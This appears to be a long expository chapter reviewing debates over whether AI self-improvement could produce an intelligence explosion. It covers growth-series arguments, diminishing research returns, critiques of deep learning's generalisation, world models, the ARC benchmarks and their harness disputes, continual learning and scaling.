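AI systems often improve quickly at first and then get stuck. Walsh used this history to argue that a machine could improve itself infinitely many times and still have a ceiling. Let it start with intelligence 1 and gain 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, so that each gain is half the last. After *n* terms the sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

equals 2 − 1/2^(*n*−1). The distance to 2 halves at every step, so the machine gets as close to 2 as anyone likes but never passes it.

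Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains don't always have a ceiling. His example is the harmonic series:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, as grouping its terms shows. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, because each is at least 1/4. The next four terms also add up to more than 1/2, since each is at least 1/8, and so do the next eight. There is always another such group, so the sum eventually passes any number.

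The table compares the two series with steady gains of 10 per cent, as in Chalmers's argument.

| Number of terms or generations | Each gain half the last | Harmonic series | Steady gains of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 | 2.36 |
| 100 | just under 2 | 5.19 | about 12,500 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 7.49 | about 2 × 10⁴¹ |

Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but his series grows too slowly to produce an explosion. It needs 12,367 terms to pass 10, which would take about a thousand years if each generation took a month. Passing 100 would take around 10⁴³ generations. Speeding up the generations doesn't solve the problem. If each took half as long as the one before, all of them would fit into two months, but long before the sum reached 10, a generation would have to finish in less time than light needs to cross an atom.

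Walsh chose a series of halving gains to show that endless improvement can have a ceiling, and Yampolskiy chose his series to show that it need not. Whether there is a ceiling depends on how fast the gains shrink in practice, but neither of them took his series from data or tried to estimate that rate. Walsh also suggested that the problems may get harder faster than the machine gets better, as Allen and Greaves had argued with their complexity brake. Yampolskiy thought it just as possible that a better machine would find more valuable improvements.

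### Ceilings and unsolvable problems

Walsh's last two arguments concern limits on what any machine can do. Some limits are physical, such as the speed of light, and complex systems sometimes have others that nobody designed. One example is Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primate brains that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence may have similar limits. Walsh saw no reason to think humans are close to these limits, but little reason to think the limits are far above us.

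Hutter's examples show that the room for improvement depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, a perfect strategy is easy to learn, and no superintelligence could beat someone who uses it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but calculating it would take an impractical amount of computing, so players can keep improving for a very long time. Hutter doubts that humans are near the limit in the world at large, though he can't rule it out. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to that limit.

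Go offers some evidence on whether there is a ceiling just above human intelligence. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and, after three days of playing against itself, was far better than any human. People were still well short of what was possible after centuries of expert play. One board game can't show that the same is true of science or politics, but it makes a ceiling just above human level look less likely. A much higher ceiling would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't prevent one from starting.

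The sixth argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how much calculation a problem requires. Some problems need about 2^*n* steps for *n* items, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case. For example, no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop. Walsh concedes that AI mostly relies on heuristics (rules of thumb that work in typical cases), but he notes that some problems are too hard even to approximate well.

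Yampolskiy reasonably replies that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve unsolvable problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. He goes too far in claiming that other kinds of computer, such as quantum computers, avoid most of these limits. Quantum computers can't solve undecidable problems, and nobody has shown that they can solve the hardest search problems quickly. Complexity would stop an intelligence explosion only if designing better AI were one of the problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. It may be, but Walsh doesn't show this, and human researchers have made progress on it with heuristics.

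### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the software engineer who wrote the neural-network library Keras, made a more sweeping objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence belongs to a whole system and can't grow indefinitely inside one brain or machine. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he wrote that this system includes the body, other people and culture, and that the environment is what currently limits human intelligence. A gifted child who grew up without human contact would not become a scientist. Chollet expected both human and machine intelligence to keep improving, but at a linear pace (Mind Matters, 2018).

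Part of Chollet's essay relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and that a human is specialised in being human just as an octopus is specialised in being an octopus.

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses coin tosses to explain why the no free lunch theorem matters little. Someone who knows nothing about a coin can use Laplace's rule: after *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule's estimate soon approaches the bias of any coin. Averaged over every possible sequence, the rule does no better than guessing, but that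 average gives as much weight to a thousand heads followed by a tail as to a thousand heads followed by another head. The real world has regularities, and some methods exploit more of them than others. For example, humans can work on the Moon and octopuses can't, although evolution prepared neither for it.

This answers the point about the theorem. Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo Zero again to respond to the point about culture. A talented person who had to work out Go strategy alone would lose to a professional, but the program worked it out alone and surpassed every human player. He adds that human civilisation also learned without an outside teacher.

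But AlphaGo Zero had the unusual advantage that a computer can simulate Go perfectly and at enormous speed, so the program could get all the experience it needed from its own games. No one can simulate a new drug's effects on patients that well. Chollet's claim about the environment is therefore much stronger for medicine than for Go. AI research lies in between, because its experiments run on computers but the large ones take weeks and are very expensive.

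In an interview on the AI Podcast, François Chollet made the objection without relying on the theorem. Self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing", he said, but speeding up one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This argument is more persuasive than the essay's title. It gives a reason to expect an intelligence explosion to slow down, but it can't show that one is impossible without evidence about which bottleneck comes first and how hard it would be to remove. Chollet later designed the ARC tests to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills.

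### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow as the singularity requires. Defenders of the singularity usually envision machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes a model in which the same increase takes less than eighteen months.

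Such growth would also have to last, but fast growth often slows. A well-known model from 1960, a hyperbola fitted to past data, predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. It is actually a little over 8 billion, and demographers expect it to level off this century. Thorstad therefore wants unusually strong evidence for sustained acceleration. He also gives further reasons to expect a slowdown: good ideas run out, bottlenecks appear, physical resources are limited, and hardware improvements yield much smaller gains in intelligence.

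Thorstad's evidence that new ideas get harder to find comes mostly from economists. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that although Moore's law held for computer chips from 1971 to 2014, each doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort by the end as it had at the start. Thorstad argues that using machines as researchers wouldn't help, because the easy discoveries run out whoever is looking for them.

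Thorstad uses the chip figures against Bostrom, who models the speed of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort rises with the machine's intelligence, growth is exponential when recalcitrance stays constant and hyperbolic when it falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom thought recalcitrance had fallen in the history of computing, because he assumed that constant effort had kept computers doubling in power. Thorstad replies that effort rose eighteenfold, so recalcitrance must have increased.

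The eighteenfold rise doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures the effort needed for a doubling, while Bostrom's quantity is the effort needed for one more unit. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of about 3 million in those 43 years, so the last doubling added about 1.5 million times as many transistors as the first. It took only eighteen times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously.

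The same figures can even support the case for an explosion. If machines had done the chip research, and their output had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, the research force would have grown by a factor of 3 million while the work needed for a doubling grew by a factor of only 18. Each doubling would then have come sooner than the last. In the growth equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*^*p*, the power *p* would be about 1.8, well above the 1 that separates exponential growth from an explosion. So a runaway is possible even if ideas get much harder to find, provided the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

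This calculation leaves out a lot, including the new factories that chip companies need, which take years to build however many researchers there are. Thorstad similarly argues that one process nobody can speed up, whether in mining, manufacturing or power supply, may delay all the others. The calculation's least certain assumption is that a chip with twice as many transistors does twice as much useful research. Thorstad's last argument challenges assumptions of this kind.

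### More hardware, and the problem of the scale

The largest processors had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad observes that if intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and it's hard to say what this would mean. He relies on work by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who compared computing power with results in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil. In all five fields, computing power grew exponentially over time while results improved roughly linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

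Whether progress in chess and Go looks linear or exponential depends heavily on the scale. Players' strength is measured in Elo points. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 in expected score, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in odds. The findings on weather and oil are harder to dismiss, because the people who use those predictions care about the accuracy itself. Thorstad invites anyone who distrusts these measures to suggest others that show consistent exponential gains. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't establish that the existing measures track intelligence.

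Hutter's chess example shows that the choice of scale can create a mathematical singularity without any change in how a program plays. If perfect play scores 1 and a program's score at time *t* is *t*, the program improves steadily and reaches perfection at *t* = 1. If the same program is scored by 1/(1 − *t*) instead, its score is 1,000 at *t* = 0.999 and infinite at *t* = 1. Hutter thinks the first scale is more sensible for chess, and he favours a general measure of intelligence that also runs from 0 to 1. It averages how well an agent achieves its goals across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Intelligence can't be infinite on such a measure, but the measure doesn't show how much a small gain near the top would matter in practice.

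Walsh and Chalmers knew about this problem. Walsh pointed out that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, then assumed that a reasonable scale exists. His halving series needs one because its terms are amounts of intelligence. If each unit stands for a tenfold increase in research output, a machine that rises from 1 to a ceiling of 2 becomes ten times as productive, not twice. Yampolskiy's series, the proportionality thesis and Thorstad's claim that intelligence lags behind hardware have the same weakness. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a more recent philosophical paper, goes further and doubts that all intelligent systems fit on a single line from less to more intelligent. It notes that predictions of an explosion sometimes rely on such a line.

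Walsh's other arguments rely on weaker assumptions about measuring intelligence. His arguments about the fast-thinking dog, the human threshold and the limits of intelligence require only that we can tell which of two systems is more capable. His distinction between doing a task and improving at it requires a comparison of two skills. Undecidable problems remain undecidable however intelligence is measured. Chollet's bottlenecks and the findings of Bloom and colleagues concern time, effort and output, which people can measure without defining intelligence.

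Chalmers also proposed a version of his argument that does not depend on general intelligence. It assumes that some ability, such as programming, amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can build a system with more still. It also assumes that improving this ability improves others, though he left open how closely they would be linked. Runaway progress in programming, for example, might do little for diplomacy. But this version lets researchers set aside the dispute over what intelligence means and try to measure how much faster AI software improves when AI systems do more of the work, and whether the effect grows or fades as the easy improvements run out.

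## 2018 to 2026: pattern learning, understanding and the tests meant to tell them apart

An AI system that takes over AI research will face problems whose answers aren't in its training data. Some doubters think neural networks are bad at solving such problems. In their view, a network trained on examples learns surface regularities that work as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but it fails on other cases that a person who understood the subject would find easy. More training of the same kind would then cover more familiar cases without producing general intelligence. This view is hard to settle directly because there is no agreed measure of understanding. But the doubters described fairly specific tasks they said networks couldn't do, and researchers have since tried many of them on newer networks.

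### Marcus on familiar and unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, had worried about this since the 1990s. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. It copied new even numbers well but turned 1111 into 1110, because it had never been trained to copy a 1 in the last position. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) described this as the difference between interpolation, which fills the gaps between known examples, and extrapolation, which goes beyond them.

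In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall of bricks. A widely shared video described a DeepMind network as realising that it should tunnel through the bricks. But when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or added a wall in the middle of the screen, a newer DeepMind system failed. Robin Jia and Percy Liang found the same weakness in reading. When they inserted a distracting sentence into passages that sixteen models had to answer questions about, average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

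Marcus listed ten problems with deep learning, including its opacity and its inability to tell causes from correlations. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens his list to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's survey of an earlier generation of AI. Marcus also wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 but under 21 can immediately say who has one.

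This claim held for about two and a half years, until OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words in 2020 and it generally used them correctly in new sentences. The related complaint that networks need too much data still applies. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need more than 20,000 years to hear as many words as GPT-3 was trained on.

Marcus's conclusion that deep learning must be combined with other techniques is harder to test. In 2025 he argued that language models that run computer code are the hybrid systems he had asked for. That is a reasonable reading, but it makes his position a weaker reason to expect delay, because the models learned to write the code through deep learning.

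### Word problems and irrelevant kiwis

In 2024, *GSM-Symbolic*, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested about two dozen language models on altered school arithmetic problems, including some with distracting sentences. The researchers turned 100 questions from a popular set into templates with changeable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. Scores varied from one version to another, and most models did slightly worse than on the original questions. The researchers took this as a sign that models match patterns they have seen.

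Some of that variation is luck. A model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent will usually score between 72 and 88 on a set of 100 questions. In the second experiment, which gave stronger evidence, the team added a detail that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, a man picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted those five from the total. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini lost about 65 percentage points on such questions, while OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from about 95 to 77 per cent.

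Mirzadeh and colleagues reported no evidence of formal reasoning. They didn't test people, who also fall for irrelevant details, and accuracy fell much less in the best model, which suggested that the weakness might shrink. The kiwi problem is now too famous to be a good test. Competition problems written after a model's training are better tests, and in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models may still be easier to distract than people, but it's hard to argue that they can't reason through several steps.

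### The Tower of Hanoi

A second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on four puzzles that the researchers could make harder one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so three discs take at least 7 moves and ten take at least 1,023.

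Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models were ahead at medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both collapsed on harder puzzles. For the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to about zero by ten discs. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped.

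Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author, published a rebuttal within days. He objected that the models had run out of room to print their answers and that some of the puzzles had no solution. He later said he had intended the paper partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but anyone can check both objections.

The output limit explains only part of the collapse. If each move takes about 10 tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 6,400 moves. Twelve discs need 4,095 moves and thirteen need 8,191, so the task becomes impossible at thirteen discs, well beyond the point where Claude's accuracy collapsed. Lawsen was right that some of the river-crossing puzzles were unsolvable. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without certain combinations being left together, and there is no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three.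 The Apple team had counted these cases as failures.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Once they removed the impossible crossings, models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs. But the models still failed at around eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, even when they could work in short stages. Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant's AI laboratory solved the twenty-disc version, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They asked a small model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers.

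This rules out the explanation that the model doesn't know the rule for choosing a move. It failed because it was unreliable over a long procedure, which matters a great deal in practice. Doubters can still point out that people designed the division into single steps and the voting.

### An octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller of Saarland University argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Their argument doesn't depend on any particular model.

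In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable and learns to predict the replies, though it has never seen anything the pair write about. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can handle small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult, it can reply that it's a great idea, because similar messages have received similar praise. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would be useless, since it can't connect the words with sticks or bears.

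Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, the best-known language model of the time, and got nonsense. Current models give sensible advice. This refutes the prediction that a system trained only on text can't handle such a request, at least when there is enough text. The octopus had overheard only two people, whereas a language model is trained on many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons, and the relations among those descriptions evidently carry a lot of information about the world.

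Bender and Koller can reply that giving useful advice isn't the same as understanding, and no test score will settle that. But current models are no longer good examples of their argument, because developers train them on images as well as text and use reinforcement learning to reward code that produces the right result when it runs. Bender and Koller had allowed that a system might learn some meaning from such extra data. So even if they were right that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, that would give little reason to expect slow progress from systems that learn from more than form.

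### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun raised a more practical objection in a January 2022 interview. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it, and that no text explains this because it's too obvious. He thought even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within a year or so, language models were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

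His paper of that year, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, contains a better argument. A system that can plan needs to predict the consequences of actions it hasn't taken, but predicting every detail of the next video frame is wasteful because most of the details don't matter. When a car drives past a tree, no one can predict how each leaf will move, and the driver doesn't need to know.

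LeCun therefore proposed a design that turns the present scene into a compact representation and predicts only the representation of what comes next. The system can then plan in four steps:

1. It represents the present situation and the goal.
2. It considers several possible sequences of actions.
3. Its world model predicts the representation that each sequence would lead to.
4. It carries out the beginning of the sequence that ends closest to the goal, and then plans again.

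Meta built a version called V-JEPA 2 in 2025. It learned from over a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then control an arm in laboratories it had no data from, and it picked up and placed objects in roughly two thirds to four fifths of attempts. This is good evidence that the approach works for simple manipulation, but not yet that it leads to general intelligence sooner than language models do.

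LeCun also estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a very large language model gets from all its training text. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes per second, which comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still develop normal intelligence, so the comparison is better evidence that video is plentiful than that intelligence requires it.

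He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models. In 2026 he still rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence, partly because he expects their errors to compound over long answers. The table example shows that he underestimated what people write down. It doesn't test his claim that a system needs a world model, because a language model might have formed one while learning to predict text.

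There is direct evidence that small networks sometimes form internal representations of what their training data describes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered this representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

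### Orbits without gravity

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated about ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next, which it learned to do extremely accurately. A single rule, Newton's law of gravity, explains all these orbits. The force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them, or *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*².

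To test whether the network had learned anything like this, the team trained it further to predict the force on a planet. They used only a small number of examples, because a network that already represented gravity should need few. They then used a program that searches for simple formulas to describe the network's predictions. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's, and each sample of solar systems produced a different one. General language models from 2025 also failed when the team gave them orbits and a few of the forces, though those models can recite Newton's law.

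The network didn't need the law for its original task. Planets move in ellipses, and anyone who has seen enough of an orbit can continue the curve without thinking about forces, as Johannes Kepler did decades before Newton. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that accurate predictions don't show a network has learned a world model, but weaker evidence that networks can't learn one.

Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained a network to predict positions as continuous numbers instead of tokens, using slightly noisy data. These changes were enough for it to fit ellipses. When the researchers also limited it to the most recent positions, so that it could no longer use the whole curve, it developed representations of the forces. They chose these limits knowing which law they hoped it would learn, and somebody looking for an unknown law wouldn't have that knowledge.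 Even so, the original failure looks like a result of how the network was trained rather than a limit on all networks.

### Intelligence as learning speed

François Chollet, whose argument about bottlenecks came up earlier, thought that researchers had been testing the wrong thing. People who play chess well must have learned it, so their skill shows that they can learn. A chess program may owe its skill to millions of practice games or to its programmers. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Leaving out the weights, the formula for each task is

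skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over a range of tasks. A system that masters an unfamiliar game after ten rounds is more intelligent than one that needs ten thousand, if both started with the same knowledge. Practice can buy any level of skill, but it also increases the denominator.

To put this into practice, he made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles on coloured grids. In one, each input grid contains several small shapes, and the output is a single copy of the shape that appears most often. The solver must infer the rule from a few pairs of inputs and outputs, then draw the output for a new input, including choosing the size of the grid. Other puzzles involve completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, counting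 and contact, and almost every one has its own rule.

Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle ARC. He thought a system that solved it at human level would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. But he called this "highly speculative" and warned that ARC might have shortcuts he hadn't foreseen. He admitted that nobody had established whether ARC scores predicted anything useful.

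### Three versions of ARC

The table shows how scores on each version have changed. The first two versions use grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, and the player has to work out the goal.

| Version | Launch | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 20% (best competition entry, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 3% (OpenAI's o3, 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
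| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% (best model at launch) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

For nearly five years, making language models larger did little to raise their scores on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent, and GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent four years later. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* revisits a 2024 podcast in which Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI and said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. In December 2024, a preview of o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much compute. Chollet accepted this as a genuine advance in handling new tasks, though not as AGI.

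His prediction failed as most people understood it, because o3 is a language model with further training, though he could still say that he had meant models that only predict text. In March 2026, a month after the 98 per cent result, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* still cited networks' "persistent difficulty" with ARC. Its underlying point is that nothing in the design of a network guarantees systematic reasoning. High scores don't contradict this, because training can produce an ability that the design doesn't guarantee.

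Solving ARC-AGI-1 also turned out to require less than Chollet had hoped. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million parameters, trained entirely on ARC data, that solved about 76 per cent of the public puzzles after about four hours on one chip, but only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. The company reported this result itself, on puzzles that anyone can download. Even so, a network that can only do grid puzzles is not a general learner, so the weakness is more in the test, as Chollet had warned, than in his definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same worry about the whole series, which may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

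Chollet's formula for intelligence counts knowledge and experience, and he mentioned computing only as something that others might add. Even so, high cost is sometimes presented as a failure of intelligence in his sense. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000 and cited this as support for his definition, but it measured efficiency by comparing cost with performance.

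### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring experience because it counts the actions a player takes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games before launch. AI systems' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent in March 2026 to about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July, and then to the two very different results for GPT-6 Astra.

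The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's model and keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with it. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress the record when it gets long. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with this harness, and the run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

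OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping past reasoning and compressing the record tripled the scores of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's settings, Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

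With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Much of the difficulty in the Standard harness seems to lie in deciding what to write down. OpenAI's objection is reasonable, because a human player can remember the previous moves. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should manage with its own notes, and that companies' models are only comparable if they play under the same conditions. TNW corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like increase is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large.

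Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported the harsher criticism that Astra's records relied on "heavy prompt optimization". For ARC-AGI-3, this doesn't match ARC Prize's description of the adapter as managing memory and containing no advice on the games.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games. With the adapter, Astra at its highest effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, calling the result "a meaningful step change" in how efficiently a model learns new environments. The result is strong evidence against the claim that networks can't adapt to anything unfamiliar.

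The foundation nevertheless says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and Chollet reviewed its statement before publication. Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life. It had also said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Chollet's formula suggests a further reason for caution. Astra needed little experience of each game, but it started with far more prior knowledge than any human player, and nobody knows how to measure prior knowledge, which is part of the formula's denominator. On the other hand, each new version of ARC has lasted less time than the one before. The first lasted five years, the second about one, and the third less than six months.

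### Learning on the job

Astra's parameters stay fixed, so it loses whatever it worked out about one game once the software deletes its notes and stored reasoning. The missing ability that doubters named most often in 2025 and 2026 was continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training has ended. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, cited its absence as one reason AI agents might need a decade to become really useful colleagues.

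Developers keep the parameters fixed partly because new learning damages old skills. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then taught it to add two. It quickly lost the ability to add one, because the same parameters stored both skills and the second round of training overwrote them. A company can also serve millions of people cheaply with one set of parameters, and it can test a fixed model before release. A model that changed every day could develop dangerous behavior after testing. Developers would also need a reliable way to tell which experiences it should learn from, and most users never say whether an answer was any good.

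Written notes are a partial replacement. *ARC-AGI Arcade*, from Agno, a company that sells software for building agents, reports that the score of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 37.33 to 96.42 after it received notes that another model had written. The notes may mostly have explained how to play those particular games, so the result doesn't show that the model became better at games in general. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that revises its notes as it plays. Each entry has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed), so that a wrong guess is less likely to mislead the agent for the rest of the game.

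Long contexts, which let a model take in more text, also help. But an agent that reads and writes 50 tokens a second fills a context of a million tokens in under six hours. Its software then has to discard or summarise earlier work, and a summary can leave out a detail that matters later. Notes work best for things people can put into words, such as a client's preferences or where a program keeps its files. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by having each new pupil read the previous pupil's written instructions, so that no pupil practises long enough to get good. The comparison fits skills that depend on practice better than it fits most office work, where written instructions already help a lot.

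Researchers have recently tried to update a model's parameters without making it forget what it has learned. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on new facts in three ways and tested it on older questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training and by 71 per cent with a common method that trains only a small add-on. When they updated only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts just as well. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own study material from a passage and train on that material. It then answered 47 per cent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5 per cent when it trained on the passage alone. The model still forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

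Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) used a language model's ability to learn from its context to teach it new skills. They showed one copy of the model an example of how to do a task, then trained a second copy, which hadn't seen the example, to respond as the first did. The model forgot less of what it already knew than it does in ordinary training. None of these experiments comes close to the months of varied work in which an employee learns thousands of related things and notices which ones matter.

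One narrow form of continual learning is already in commercial use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, said in September 2025 that it was retraining its autocompletion model on whether users accepted its suggestions and releasing new versions several times a day. Whether a user accepts a suggestion is an unusually quick and clear signal, so this method would be hard to copy in jobs where results take months to appear.

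The gap may matter less for an intelligence explosion than for ordinary work. An AI laboratory can collect the results of thousands of experiments and train the next model on them, so learning would happen once per release instead of once per day. This would slow the loop, especially if judging research ideas takes practice that notes don't capture, but it wouldn't prevent the loop from starting.

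## 2020 to 2026: scaling laws and the case that scaling alone is not enough

Many optimists see no need to identify the abilities neural networks lack, because earlier gaps closed when developers used more compute. They cite this pattern and scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model improves with its size and data. Doubters mostly accept the formulas but disagree with the optimists about how much the predicted improvement matters and how long anyone can pay for it.

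### The bitter lesson

In a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to work as if the available computing power were fixed, so they build their own knowledge into their programs. This helps for a while, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it eventually outperforms theirs. In chess, programs based on massive search beat those built around human understanding of the game. Much the same happened in Go and speech recognition. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could use unlimited computing power.

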